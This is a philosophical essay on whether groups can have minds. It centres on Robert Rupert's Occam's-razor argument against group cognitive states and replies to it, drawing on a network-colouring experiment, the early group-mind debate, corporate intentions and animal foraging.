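# Can a Group of Interacting Agents Be a Single Mind? Occam's Razor, Group Minds and Networks of AI Agents

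## What it means for a group to be one mind

A group mind, in the literal sense that philosophers and psychologists debate, is a mind that belongs to a group in addition to any minds its members have. People often say that a committee regrets a decision or that a team believes it can win. Most philosophers take these sentences as shorthand for facts about the members, while a minority take some of them literally. Much of the dispute is about whether a group mind is an unnecessary assumption. The answer affects how to explain the behaviour of companies, ant colonies and ships' crews, and now also of groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by choosing their own actions.

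In a laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006) put 38 students at separate workstations and gave each of them control of one point in a network. Students could change the colour of their point at any time. They had to colour the whole network so that no two linked points matched, using only the smallest number of colours that made a solution possible. In most trials, each student saw their own point, the points linked to it, and a bar showing roughly how much progress the group had made. Partitions hid the other screens, and students were not allowed to talk. They had five minutes per trial and solved 31 of 38, with a median time of 44 seconds for the solved trials.

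Together, the 38 students produced a solution that none of them could have produced from their own position in the network. This is a weaker result than a group outthinking its members, because the students were limited more by their positions than by their abilities. Four of the six network designs needed only two colours, and anyone who saw and controlled such a network could solve it by colouring one point and alternating outward. A later study, *From “In” to “Over”*, gave individuals this role, each working alone with a view of the whole network, and reports impressive performance on three types of problem, including colouring. Still, the group succeeded, and one may ask what it would add to say that the group thought its way to the answer.

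### Four claims

Someone who says so might mean any of four things, each of which asks for more than the one before:

1. The members work jointly. What each does depends on what the others do, and they bring about the result together.
2. The group is an agent. It has goals itself and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way.
3. The group has cognitive states of its own. A cognitive state is a state, such as a belief, memory or intention, that helps to produce intelligent behaviour in the thing that has it.
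4. The group is conscious. There is something that it is like to be the group, as there is something that it is like to be a person in pain.

The students in the colouring experiment clearly worked together, but one can accept that without concluding that they formed a single mind. In one session, Kearns and colleagues paid all 38 students $5 whenever the whole network was coloured correctly. In the other, they paid each student whose own point ended up a different colour from its neighbours. Only the first arrangement gave the students a common goal, and even then each of the 38 held that goal individually. On this view, 38 agents each had a reason to adjust their colours, and the solved network was the combined result of their adjustments.

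The case for calling the 38 students an agent rests on their collective behaviour. Conflicts tended to disappear wherever in the network they arose, and when the network got stuck, a student often freed it. In 181 logged incidents, a student brought a conflict into a neighbourhood that had none, and many students explained that they did this to get the whole network out of a dead end. A group that heads for the same kind of end state from many positions, and escapes dead ends on the way, looks goal-directed, which is enough for agency on a lenient standard. One can accept this and still hold that the group believed nothing, since every belief about colours was some student's belief. But this position treats agency as only a pattern in outward behaviour. Philosophers who think that having a goal already means being in an inner state that produces the behaviour will not separate agency from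 cognitive states.

If the group had a cognitive state, the best candidate would be the pattern of colours across the network at a given moment. That pattern shows where conflicts remain, and it determined which students had reason to act next, though in most trials no student could see the whole pattern. A defender of group cognition might call it the group's working memory without supposing that the 38 students felt anything as a group.

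Szanto (2014), in *How to Share a Mind*, argues that some groups have minds but no conscious experience. He calls this the zombie conception, after the philosopher's zombie, a being that acts like a conscious one but has no experience. As he lays it out, the usual argument against group minds is that having a mind means having conscious states, and groups have none, so they have no minds. Szanto agrees that groups have no conscious states but denies that a mind requires them.

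He also requires more than scattered cognitive states for a group to be one mind. The group must have beliefs and goals that help explain what it does, and it must keep them fairly consistent and open to evidence. It must also integrate them into a single point of view, from which it can acknowledge a conclusion and revise its beliefs to fit. The colouring group fails this last requirement because it cannot endorse a colouring or give a reason for it. A company with a board, minutes and voting rules comes closer, and such organisations are Szanto's typical candidates. A group could therefore have a memory of its own and still not be one mind.

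### Distributed cognition and group cognition

Distributed cognition is problem solving spread over several people and their tools, whether or not the group itself thinks. Group cognition is the stronger idea that some cognitive states or processes belong to the group itself, in addition to those of its members. It is easy to infer the stronger idea from the weaker one, but the philosopher Kirk Ludwig has argued against that inference.

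Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) make a good case for the view he opposes in *Recognizing group cognition*. They look at particular capacities, chiefly problem solving and memory, rather than argue about what makes a process cognitive in general. Citing recent studies, they argue that these capacities, which psychologists attribute to individuals, can be attributed just as aptly to groups. Their argument relies on a principle of parity, which holds that if a process would count as cognition inside one head, it should count as cognition when a group carries it out.

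Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, replies that arguments of this kind are either invalid or assume what they set out to prove. "The group solved the problem" can mean that several agents together produced one outcome, which requires no further agent. Similarly, "the students surrounded the library" can be true even though no single student can surround a library, and nobody infers an additional student from it. Ludwig adds that it makes no difference whether any member could have done the task alone. If he is right, the feature that makes the colouring experiment striking is no evidence for a group agent. His reply is strong against any inference from success alone, but it does not show that groups lack cognitive states. How a group succeeds might still provide a better reason to ascribe them.

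To say what such a state would have to be like, it helps to distinguish three sorts of intentionality, a contrast best known from the work of the philosopher John Searle. In philosophy, a state has intentionality if it is about something, whether or not anyone is acting on purpose. A student's belief that the next point is red has original intentionality, because it is about that point without anyone having to interpret it. The progress bar on the screen has derived intentionality, because it represents the state of the network only because people designed it and read it that way. If an onlooker says that the network "wants" to get rid of its last conflict, the intentionality is merely as-if. Saying that a thermostat "wants" a warmer room is useful in the same way, though nothing in the thermostat is literally about the room.

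To think as a person does, a group would need states of its own that have original intentionality. The pattern of colours carries information about conflicts, but whatever meaning it has seems to come from the students who respond to it, so it looks more like the progress bar than the belief. A defender of group minds can answer that a neuron's firing means nothing to the neuron, and that a brain state gets its content from its role in the whole brain. Whether that answer succeeds depends on what gives any state original intentionality, and philosophers don't agree on that.

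### Supervenience and Occam's razor

Almost no one in this debate believes in a group spirit that could exist, or change, independently of the members. The standard view is that a group's states supervene on its members, which means that the group's states cannot differ unless something about the members or their arrangement differs. For example, if a few links in a finished colouring were moved while all 38 students kept their choices of colour, linked points might clash, and the network would no longer be solved. But if the colours and the links both stay the same, the network cannot be solved in one case and unsolved in the other.

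Defenders of group minds accept supervenience as readily as their opponents do. Few people have argued for the group mind at greater length than the psychologist William McDougall. Yet in *The Group Mind* (1920) he provisionally rejected the idea of a unitary consciousness over and above that of the members, and wrote that the collective system "consists of the same stuff as the individual minds". Almost a century later, Szanto also denies that a group mind is an extra entity. Supervenience alone therefore cannot settle whether groups have minds. The temperature of a gas supervenes on its molecules, but physicists still use the concept because it helps explain things. The open question is whether the beliefs and memories of groups are useful in the same way.

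Occam's razor is the rule that, other things being equal, one should prefer the explanation that assumes less. At first sight it favours explanations in terms of individuals. All sides agree that the 38 students had beliefs and intentions. Together with the layout of the links, these seem enough to account for every change of colour. A separate group belief would then be an extra assumption that explains nothing more.

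An early version of this complaint came from the sociologist Robert MacIver, whom McDougall quotes at length. MacIver argued that people's minds change under one another's influence, but also under the influence of their physical surroundings, and that positing a super-individual mind on that ground is "surely gratuitous". He added that there would be no end to such minds, since if England has one, Birmingham and each of its wards should have one too. McDougall replied that how much organisation a group mind requires is a question of degree, and that zoologists have the same trouble saying where one animal stops and the next begins in a sponge or a Portuguese man-o'-war. This reply addresses the worry about boundaries better than the worry that group minds are superfluous, which the philosopher Robert Rupert has since developed into a full argument.

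The words "other things being equal" mean that positing a group mind could still be justified if it explained something that the members and their arrangement did not, or explained it better. The colouring experiment offers a possible example. When Kearns and colleagues added links to a simple ring, each student's task became harder, because there were more neighbours to avoid with the same two colours. Yet the groups got faster, with the average trial falling from 144 seconds on the plain ring to 66 seconds on the ring with twenty added links. The difference seems to depend on the average distance between points, which is a property of the network as a whole. But an explanation in terms of distance doesn't involve any group belief or memory, so an individualist can accept it.

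### Group minds in fashion and out of it

*Collective memory, group minds, and the extended mind thesis* (Wilson, 2005) traces the idea of a group mind to two sources. One is the study of crowds between about 1870 and 1920. Its most enduring book, Gustave Le Bon's *The Crowd* (1895), claimed that crowds have their own psychology, which is emotional and unconscious, while an individual's is rational and controlled. Wilhelm Wundt, Émile Durkheim and McDougall, who worked in the same tradition, thought better of groups and credited collective thought with achievements that individuals could not manage alone. The other source is biology, where the entomologist William Morton Wheeler described the ant colony as an organism in 1911 and later coined the word "superorganism".

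Wilson finds that the writers on crowds kept shifting between two claims. One is that the group itself reasons or remembers. The other, which he names the social manifestation thesis, is that individuals have some psychological capacities that they show only in groups. For example, a man may feel a fury in a mob that he would never feel at home, but he is still the one who feels it. McDougall makes this shift mid-sentence in his case for the collective mind. He says that a society's actions can differ greatly from the sum of what its members would do without the relations that bind them, and then restates this, "in other words", as the claim that each man thinks differently as a member than he does alone. MacIver noticed that in this restatement it is still each man who thinks.

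The most thorough attack came in 1924, when the American psychologist Floyd Allport published *Social Psychology*. He called the belief in collective minds the group fallacy and held that the psychology of groups is "essentially and entirely a psychology of individuals". He argued that consciousness depends on a nervous system, which a crowd lacks. He added that explaining a riot by the irrational nature of the crowd mind is circular, because it explains what crowds do by what crowds generally do. The charge of circularity was a fair criticism of explanations like Le Bon's. The point about nervous systems is an argument against group consciousness, an idea McDougall had already given up.

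Allport had a different reply to the idea of the group mind as a lasting organisation, such as a church or a nation. He argued that these are sets of ideals and habits "repeated in each individual mind", which would vanish if all the members died at once. McDougall could have agreed that they would vanish, but he would have disputed the word "repeated", because he thought that the parts of the system in different minds complement one another. The colouring experiment supports McDougall on this point, since in most trials no student had the complete solution in mind. Allport would then reply that each student was responding to stimulation from others, and that nothing further needs explaining.

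Allport's side won. In *The Group Fallacy in Relation to Social Science* he wrote that the theory of the crowd's separate mental life "seems to have perished", although people still talked as if it were true. According to a review of Bryce Huebner's book *Macrocognition*, the theory was discredited partly by the rise of behaviourism, which discouraged appeals to hidden mental entities of any kind. Politics also helped to discredit it. As early as 1920 McDougall felt obliged to assure his readers that he had no sympathy with philosophers who made the state a "semi-divine person".

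The return of the idea of group minds gathered pace in the 1990s, and Szanto distinguishes two sources. Some philosophers of social life began to argue that certain groups have beliefs and aims that facts about the members cannot fully explain. Margaret Gilbert wrote of "plural subjects" from 1989, and Christian List and Philip Pettit published *Group Agency* in 2011. Meanwhile, researchers on cognition were studying how people remember and solve problems together. The best-known example is Edwin Hutchins's 1995 work on a ship's navigation team. The biologist David Sloan Wilson proposed in 1997 that groups can evolve into units that decide, remember and learn, and pointed to bee colonies and buffalo herds. In literary studies, Alan Palmer ascribed a mind to a fictional town.

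The debate continues. In *Questioning Two Common Assumptions concerning Group Agency and Group Cognition*, Peck and Chemero (2024) dispute premises that popular accounts of group agency share. *Synchronized Minds* (2026), a psychology article on the coordination of activity between brains, is more confident and calls the idea that intentionality must reside within individual minds a "long-held myth". It argues instead that individual minds shape synchronised collective outcomes by interacting. Allport could have accepted this claim, because it says that individuals produce outcomes together and still allows any thoughts to belong to individuals, as he held.

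## The argument from Occam's razor against group minds

Robert Rupert, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, Boulder, has turned MacIver and Allport's complaint into an argument with premises we can check. He set out his doubts in *Minding one's cognitive systems* (2005), returned to them in *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds* (2011), and defended the argument against several objections in *Against Group Cognitive States* (2014).

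Rupert begins from the naturalistic rule that if a group has mental states, those states must help to cause and explain something. He treats the fact that English speakers say "England wants to retain the pound" only as a reason to look into the matter. He also narrows the target from mental states to cognitive states, because he thinks there is so little support for group consciousness that requiring a mind to be conscious would make his case too easy. His argument is therefore about whether groups have beliefs, memories and intentions of their own, whether or not they feel anything.

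It runs as follows:

1. If nobody can show that the cognitive states of groups do any distinctive work in causing and explaining behaviour, and there is "no independent reason to think they exist", it is reasonable to conclude, tentatively, that groups have none.
2. At present nobody can establish that they do such work.
3. There is no independent reason to think that they exist.
4. So we should tentatively conclude that group cognitive states do not exist.

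Rupert treats 2 and 3 as one premise, but they need different support. The word "distinctive" matters in both 1 and 2 because a group's belief has to explain something that its members' beliefs, together with the documents, buildings and other physical things they use, leave unexplained. Rupert thinks that in everyday cases there is no such thing to explain. *Group minds and explanatory simplicity* (Sprevak and Statham, 2015) quotes a passage from his 2011 paper that extends this claim to all the relevant cases, though the passage says only that complete individual-level explanations "seem" to be available. A handful of examples can't establish so general a claim, but they can put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they have found an exception, which is roughly how Rupert uses them.

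Rupert's conclusion is tentative because he regards the question as empirical, and one good case could overturn the argument. He writes at the end of the 2014 paper that "Nothing I have said precludes the existence of group cognitive states". In 2005 he allowed that group minds might one day be indispensable to the social or cognitive sciences, though their prospects "seem dim". He was still asking what kind of evidence would count in their favour in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (Rupert 2019).

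### The hiring of Sally

At several times, Microsoft has seemed to intend to develop a new operating system. If that intention was real, it should have had effects, and Rupert suggests that one would be the hiring of new staff. Suppose Sally has received a letter of offer from Microsoft, has a key to an office on its campus, and receives money in her bank account from an account in the name of "Microsoft Corporation". This happened because people in human resources talked to one another, each member of a hiring committee voted to make Sally an offer, and somebody sent the letter. Rupert finds it "gratuitous" to add a further state, belonging to Microsoft as a single entity, to explain the same facts.

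The individual-level explanation includes more than individual minds. For the making of an operating system, Sprevak and Statham list the executives' belief that the company needs one, the programmers' estimates of how long their parts will take, the memos and hard drives, and the rules about who reports to whom. Rupert can include nearly all of this, since he allows for noncognitive physical structures that people handle and pass on. It is less clear that a reporting structure is a physical structure in the way that a hard drive is. Sprevak and Statham also deny that the individual-level account is the simpler one.

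A corporate intention might be one more cause, operating alongside the committee's votes, or it might be the whole arrangement of votes, plans and rules under another description. An extra cause would be redundant, because the votes and the posted letter are enough to get Sally her offer. If the intention is the whole arrangement, it adds no cause, but it may still add information. If this committee had turned Sally down, or if other people had sat on it, Microsoft would probably have hired another programmer for the same project, and someone who knows only how the committee voted doesn't know that.

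Rupert can answer that a manager wanted a programmer and would have kept wanting one, which is surely enough to explain a single hire. But the example is small enough for a few people's plans to explain all of it. A company's conduct over several decades may be harder to explain that way.

### Would the same razor remove individual minds?

Goldstone and Gureckis (2009), in a review of research on collective behaviour, point out that cognitive scientists don't insist on explaining all behaviour neuron by neuron, even though neurons ultimately produce it. Rupert takes this as an objection that his argument proves too much. If Sally accepts the job because she wants to live near her sister, her neurons in principle provide a complete causal explanation of how her hand came to sign the contract. By Rupert's reasoning, her wish would then be unnecessary too, and we should conclude that she has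 no wishes. Since she plainly does, the reasoning must be wrong somewhere.

One of Rupert's replies relies on the clause about independent reasons. Sally has first-person evidence that she has beliefs and wishes, so an argument against her mental states fails at premise 3. Rupert concedes that introspection is unreliable, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. But a person who is wrong about which motive moved her can still be right that she has motives. He adds that many researchers think people predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position, which requires some access to their own mental states. Other researchers think people use a rough theory of beliefs and desires. If so, Rupert says, the theory's everyday success is evidence that beliefs and desires exist.

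Rupert's appeal to first-person evidence is convincing, and nobody can offer similar evidence for Microsoft. His appeal to successful prediction is riskier, because investors and rival firms predict what Microsoft will do by ascribing plans to it, often without knowing who works there. If such success is evidence that Sally has beliefs, it should be some evidence that Microsoft does too. Rupert could reply that predictions about Microsoft succeed only because of what its employees think. But predictions about Sally succeed because of what her neurons do, so he needs a reason to treat employees differently from neurons.

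His other reply, on which he puts more weight, supplies one. He distinguishes dropping redundant items within a domain, such as psychology, from dropping a whole domain. Replacing beliefs with neurons would mean giving up psychology altogether, and psychology is worth keeping because it describes patterns that no other science can express naturally. People who believe that it is raining tend to take umbrellas. Their brains may differ in many ways, and a list of all the neural arrangements that amount to this belief would be a hodgepodge. (The argument goes back to Jerry Fodor in 1974.) Dropping Microsoft's intention is a much smaller step. Both sides already accept that intentions exist and explain things, so the question is only how many the theory needs, and Rupert would leave out any that explain nothing further.

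This answers the objection as it stands, because one can drop Microsoft's intention and keep Sally's. But "remove whatever is redundant within a domain" looks doubtful as a general rule. Goldstone and Gureckis mention the volvox, a green alga that one can view as a single organism or as a collection of single-celled ones. Cells and animals both belong to biology, and biologists accept that a dog uses energy even though its cells already do.

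Rupert recognizes this difficulty and gives his own example. The mass of a rigid body is the sum of the masses of its parts and may have no causal power beyond theirs, but according to physics the body still has a mass. Rupert says a redundant item can get "an ontological free pass" if the best theory of its domain entails that it exists. So groups might have cognitive states simply because they have the structure that goes with such states in the best theory of individual minds.

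Rupert thinks that typical groups lack this structure. Cognitive scientists explain what individuals do by means of mental representations, short-term memory buffers and the like, and he finds little in groups that matches these. Groups also act differently. If I warn the police by flipping a light switch, and flip the switch by reaching for it, the chain of actions ends in a motor routine that runs more or less by itself. When a company acts, the chain ends in the actions of people, each with their own decision-making system and motor routines, though a fully automated factory might be an exception. Rupert insists that these differences show only that the free pass does not apply to groups, not that groups have no cognitive states.

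In a footnote he sketches a more ambitious argument. An agent must perform any intentional action through a basic action, which is one the agent does not perform by performing another intentional action. Groups have no basic actions, since they do everything through what their members do, and so groups never act intentionally. Believers in group agents will reject the first premise, because they think group action just is acting through the intentional actions of members.

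The free pass changes the argument more than Rupert acknowledges. A group with the right internal structure would have cognitive states even if those states did no distinctive work, so parsimony would give no reason to deny them. We would instead need to find out how closely the group's organisation resembles that of an individual mind, and Occam's razor doesn't help answer that question.

Bryce Huebner made a subtler version of the overreach objection in 2008. He argued that parts of a person's cognitive system carry the same contents as the person's own states. For instance, part of Sally's visual system may represent a red light ahead, and Sally also sees a red light ahead. Both facts belong to psychology, so the distinction between domains does not protect Sally's own states from the razor. Rupert accepts this consequence. In his view, Sally's cognition is the activity of the mechanisms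 inside her, and there is no separate personal level for the razor to remove.

That is consistent, but if Sally's seeing the light is real even though it is nothing beyond her mechanisms at work, a defender of group minds can say that Microsoft's intention is real even though it is nothing beyond its employees at work. Rupert then has to explain why the mechanisms in one head make up a cognitive system while the people in one company do not.

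### Rupert's test for cognition

Rupert's explanation starts from another objection, that a group's state should count as cognitive because being in a group changes how people behave, and the group's state therefore helps to cause intelligent behaviour. He replies that a tree can also help to cause intelligent behaviour, since someone who looks at it may go on to speak intelligently about its biology, but nobody supposes that the tree is thinking.

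Causal influence is therefore not enough to make a state cognitive. Rupert proposes to count as cognitive all the states, and only the states, of mechanisms that form part of a "relatively persisting, integrated set of mechanisms that produces intelligent behavior". He calls such a set a cognitive architecture, and takes this to be the basic explanatory notion of cognitive science. A person's cognitive architecture would include working memory and the mechanisms for language and for recognising objects, but not the tree.

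Defenders of group minds can accept a requirement of this sort. Szanto, who is one of them, agrees with Rupert's 2005 paper that anyone who talks of group beliefs is committed to a group mind that holds them. The definition doesn't mention brains, and Rupert calls it an open empirical question whether groups have cognitive architectures. A company seems a fair candidate for having one, because its departments, archives and procedures feed into one another and outlast most of its staff. The 38 students in the colouring experiment seem a poor candidate, because their arrangement lasted only as long as the experiment.

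Rupert then applies the razor to architectures. If the architectures of Microsoft's employees already account for what Microsoft does, he says, it is gratuitous to add an architecture for Microsoft. The definition then no longer settles which things are cognitive, since a company could meet it and still be ruled out because its members' minds already explain what it does. Ruling the company out on those grounds assumes that individuals come first. A defender of group minds may reasonably ask for an argument for that assumption that doesn't start from cases like Sally's, where individuals are obviously enough.

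The definition is also only one of several. In a 2011 paper, Rupert surveys proposed marks of the cognitive without settling on any, and concedes that much depends on which is right. Goldstone and Gureckis use a looser definition, under which cognition is whatever allows a system to solve problems flexibly and adaptively, in a way best interpreted as information processing. A group can meet that condition without anything like a memory buffer.

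### Patterns, realisation and ordinary speech

Sydney Shoemaker suggested to Rupert that if we keep psychology because it captures patterns that neuroscience cannot, perhaps we should keep group psychology because it captures patterns that individual psychology cannot. Rupert replied that a distinctive pattern is a reason to recognise a new kind of phenomenon, but he sees no mystery and no need for a new domain when a pattern is a straightforward combination of patterns in things of the same kind.

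One can challenge him with a case in which all the staff change. Suppose that over forty years new people take over every job at Microsoft, while the company keeps releasing operating systems, defending them against competitors and abandoning the ones that fail. Nobody's intention lasts the whole time. The early staff may have loved computers, and the later staff may have wanted a good pension. Real organisations provide for such turnover in their bylaws, which, as Goldstone and Gureckis note, define how members are replaced and how the bylaws themselves may change.

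Rupert does not discuss this case, but his remarks about norms suggest an answer. Individuals invent norms, teach them to others and write them down in policy statements, and later individuals read the statements and decide whether to comply. On this account, each generation of staff passes its plans to the next in an unbroken chain of minds and documents. This correctly explains how the pattern kept going, but it leaves out how little the pattern depended on who the people were. Thousands of other recruits, with quite different motives, would have kept it going just as well, and their possible states of mind form the same sort of hodgepodge as the brain states behind a belief in rain. Rupert relied on this feature to defend psychology against neuroscience, and he gives no convincing reason to ignore it here.

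Still, a pattern can outlast its members without being a thought. Goldstone and Gureckis describe a model, published by the economist Thomas Schelling in 1971, in which dimes and pennies stand for two classes of people. A coin moves only when the share of its neighbours from its own class falls below a modest threshold, such as 30 per cent. The coins soon separate sharply, although no coin's rule calls for that. The separation would remain even if every dime were replaced with another dime. Goldstone and Gureckis conclude that science needs group-level notions such as segregation. Rupert can agree, since he never denied that noncognitive states of groups have effects, and nobody thinks the coins have a collective belief.

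To show that a lasting pattern is a company's intention, a defender of group minds must show that it works as intentions do. The company would have to drop a plan when sales figures showed it was failing, find another way to the same goal, and keep doing so as the staff changed. Some companies probably come close. But rules requiring whoever holds a certain job to read the sales figures could also explain this behaviour, and staff turnover doesn't by itself favour either explanation.

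Mark Sprevak asked Rupert why the states of individuals shouldn't realise the states of groups. Brain states realise a belief when being in those states, in the right setting, is enough to have the belief. Employees' plans and votes might realise a company's intention in the same way, and then both the employees' states and the company's intention would be real. Rupert objects that philosophers use the idea of realisation to show how different domains fit into one physical world. Using it within a single domain, he says, "muddies such a picture to no good end".

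That reason is weak, because one computer can simulate another, so that states of the host's software realise states of the guest's software. Both kinds of state belong to computer science, and engineers use both descriptions every day. Rupert's better point is that anyone who posits two layers of cognition needs strong empirical grounds for the upper one. Engineers have such grounds for the guest computer, because it runs programs of its own.

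Rupert also suspects that a realised state is too closely tied to the states that realise it to count as independent of them. By that standard, a group's state would be independent only if its members' states did not realise it. Almost every defender of group minds accepts supervenience, so hardly any of them could meet the standard, and the question would hardly be empirical any more. He sets the suspicion aside for the sake of argument.

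Chris Heathwood and Harold Hodes objected that if it is true that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system, then Microsoft must have an intention. This is probably the objection most people would think of first. Ordinary speakers seem to take such sentences literally. Huebner cites unpublished data from Arico and colleagues, who asked people to sort sentences into figurative ones, such as "Einstein was an egghead", and literal ones. People tended to class both "Some corporations want tax cuts" and the same claim about millionaires as literally true.

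Rupert need not deny that the Microsoft sentence is true. He compares it with "The average American family consists of 3.14 persons", which was roughly true at the 2000 census. No actual family had 3.14 members, and nobody infers from the sentence that there are fractions of a person. It was true because of facts about many families, and the Microsoft sentence can likewise be true because of facts about many employees.

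The comparison answers the objection, because it shows that a sentence can be true without anything having the property its grammar suggests. It is less persuasive as an account of what the Microsoft sentence means. Microsoft is a real company, whereas "the average family" names no family. A sentence about the average family can also be replaced with a division sum, but there is no such recipe for restating Microsoft's intention as the intentions of its staff. It is unclear, for example, whether most of the staff must intend to build the new system, or only the board. List and Pettit's formal results on voting groups are a problem for the simplest recipes. Ludwig's example of students surrounding a library is a closer parallel, since the students are a real group and do surround it.

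Rupert treats shared intentions similarly. When several people carry a heavy table, it seems obvious that *they* intend to move it. He considers an account by Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden that emphasises each person's identification with the group or commitment to its goals. A team's members might each care how many games the team wins and believe that the others care too. He says that explaining the team's wins requires no cognitive material beyond those attitudes. This may be incomplete, since a team's wins also depend on how well its players coordinate during the game. But coordination is not an attitude of the team, so the objection does little to weaken his argument.

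### Foraging animals

Late in the 2014 paper, Rupert turns from everyday talk to cognitive science and looks for intelligent behaviour that one might credit to a group. He considers an example from Goldstone and Gureckis. Groups of foraging animals tend to spread over feeding sites roughly in proportion to the food. If one site holds 80 per cent of the food and another 20 per cent, about 80 per cent of the animals go to the richer site. The group uses the food efficiently, which looks like solving a problem. Goldstone and Gureckis call this "group cognition" and argue that only the group can match the distribution of the food, since an individual can be in only one place at a time.

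An individual can match it over time, however. A single great tit, a small woodland bird, divides its visits between sites in proportion to the food it has found at each. Rupert says that if a hundred great tits were released, the flock's distribution would follow by simple aggregation. A calculation supports this. If each bird has an 80 per cent chance of being at the richer site at a given moment, and the birds choose independently, the expected number there is 80, with a standard deviation of 4, so an observer would nearly always count between 70 and 90. The flock's distribution helps explain why the food gets eaten efficiently, but the cognition that explains the distribution all takes place in individual birds. The distribution is also close to an aggregative property, which is a property of a whole, such as weight, that does not depend on how the parts are organised, because any two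 birds could trade places without changing the split.

This seems right for great tits, but it fits the fish that Goldstone and Gureckis describe less well. In 1984 Godin and Keenleyside fed larvae to cichlids at the two ends of a tank, in ratios of 1:1, 2:1 and 5:1. The fish soon divided themselves roughly in proportion to the food, before many of them had caught any larvae and before most had caught one at both ends. They could not have been following the great tit's rule, which depends on what the animal has already found at each site. Perhaps they watched the food arrive, or watched one another. Either would still be an individual-level explanation, but if they watched one another, the result came from their interaction, and adding up independent choices would not predict it. Cichlids, mallards and people also tend to undermatch, which means that they spread out more evenly than the food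 does, and a rule of exact matching doesn't predict that.

Human foragers sometimes move between food sources in waves, a pattern that belongs to the group as a whole. Goldstone, Roberts and Gureckis, in *Emergent Processes in Group Behavior*, describe laboratory work aimed at predicting group patterns from individuals' beliefs, goals and cognitive capacities. When such predictions succeed, they tend to support Rupert's argument, even if no individual intended or noticed the pattern.

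His example also comes from the simplest kind of group, in which members are interchangeable and all do the same thing. Baumeister, Ainsworth and Vohs (2016), in *Groups more or less than the sum of their members*, propose that groups surpass individuals when the members are individually identified and responsible and contribute as distinct entities. A flock of great tits meets none of these conditions. In a basketball team or a ship's navigation crew, people have different roles and adjust to one another from moment to moment, so swapping two of them can change what the group can do.

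Other groups differ from the flock because their members think about the group. Maine's lobster harvesters, who risk destroying their catch by overfishing, have created their own rules to regulate fishing. Goldstone and Gureckis point out that people must monitor and enforce such rules. Some programmers write free software partly to help the movement as a whole. Rupert can still locate every thought about the group in some individual's head, as he does with norms, but his account must then include the rules and how people maintain them.

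Honeybees have no such thoughts, as far as anyone knows, and they fit the foraging model worst of all. When a swarm looks for a new nest, scouts that have found a site recruit other scouts to investigate it, and this recruitment reinforces itself until the swarm settles on one site. According to Goldstone and Gureckis, no bee has to compare the options directly or have an overview of them. Each great tit was already doing alone, over time, what the flock did all at once, but the swarm compares sites only through recruitment. An individual-level explanation would have to show how bees that never compare two sites can together choose the better one.

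## Ways to measure which explanation is simpler

Simplicity can be measured in several ways, and Sprevak and Statham argue that individual-level explanations aren't simpler than group-level ones on any of the three they consider. Suppose biologists could explain, bee by bee, how a swarm settles on the better nest site. Sprevak and Statham think it would be too hasty to conclude, as an opponent of group minds might, that this resolves the matter because an explanation that mentions only bees is simpler than one that adds a decision by the swarm.

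The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls a theory parsimonious if it requires few things to exist, and elegant if its basic principles are few and concise. Parsimony and elegance often conflict. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by assuming an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. This let them avoid complicating the laws of motion. Someone who believes in group minds may similarly be adding an entity to keep the principles of their theory simple.

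Sprevak and Statham set up the comparison in a way that seems to favour their opponents. They assume, for the sake of argument, that Microsoft is enough like a person for it to make sense to say the company has cognitive states. Their group-level explanation of Microsoft's new operating system keeps everything in the individual-level one, including the memos, and adds these states. The individual-level explanation therefore looks simpler almost by definition.

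### Counting kinds

Qualitative parsimony means assuming few kinds of thing, and quantitative parsimony means assuming few things of each kind. The philosopher David Lewis cared only about the number of kinds. He wrote in 1973, "I recognise no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony". On his view, a theory is worse for adding ghosts to a world of bodies, but not for adding more bodies.

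If Lewis is right, Occam's razor gives us little reason to reject group minds. Sprevak and Statham point out that saying Microsoft intends something is interesting only because it attributes to the company the same kind of state that its programmers have. If the company's states were completely unlike theirs, nobody would call them a mind. So someone who believes in group minds adds new instances of intention and belief, which are kinds of state that everyone already accepts.

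The result depends on how one sorts things into kinds, which is not always obvious. For example, a particle made of known parts in a new arrangement may or may not count as a new kind of particle. Similarly, an opponent could say that an intention without a brain of its own is a new kind of intention. Sprevak and Statham can correctly answer that it is not a new kind according to the group-mind hypothesis, but this doesn't show that the states of any real company fit the hypothesis. Rupert later took up that question.

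### Counting instances

Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, defends the rule that Lewis rejects. His main example is the neutrino. In the 1920s physicists noticed that when a nucleus emits an electron in beta decay, it loses more energy than the electron carries off. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen neutral particle carries the rest, and Enrico Fermi turned the idea into a theory in 1934. One neutrino would account for the missing energy, but so would two with half the energy each, or seventeen million with one seventeen-millionth each.

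All these theories add exactly one new kind of particle, so they are equal in qualitative parsimony. If the number of particles did not matter, Pauli and Fermi should have suspended judgement about how many neutrinos there were. They settled on one, and Nolan thinks it would be odd to fault them for that. He finds the same preference in Amedeo Avogadro, who proposed in 1811 that each oxygen molecule has two atoms, although any even number would have fitted the volumes in which gases combine. Later evidence supported both choices.

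Nolan allows that other virtues can outweigh this one, and that extending the rule to the social sciences would take more argument. Jansson and Tallant (2016), in *Quantitative parsimony*, use probability to justify preferring fewer things, but they do so for particular episodes of theory choice. Someone would still have to show that a company is a relevantly similar case.

The neutrino case also differs from Rupert's because, even in the theory with seventeen million neutrinos, each one carries some of the missing energy and so helps explain it. Nolan uses this to show that quantitative parsimony goes beyond the rule against assuming things that explain nothing. Rupert cites Nolan in support, but his complaint about Microsoft's intention is that it explains nothing. That complaint needs only the rule, which is far less controversial than quantitative parsimony. Someone who agrees with Lewis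 that it doesn't matter how many things of the same kind a theory assumes can still see no reason to believe in something that explains nothing.

Sprevak and Statham accept Nolan's rule and argue that group minds don't break it. They begin with the company's cognitive architecture. An individual-level explanation already has to describe how the company is organised to explain how thousands of employees produced one operating system. The group-level explanation adds no further structure and only redescribes this organisation, which both sides accept, as a cognitive architecture.

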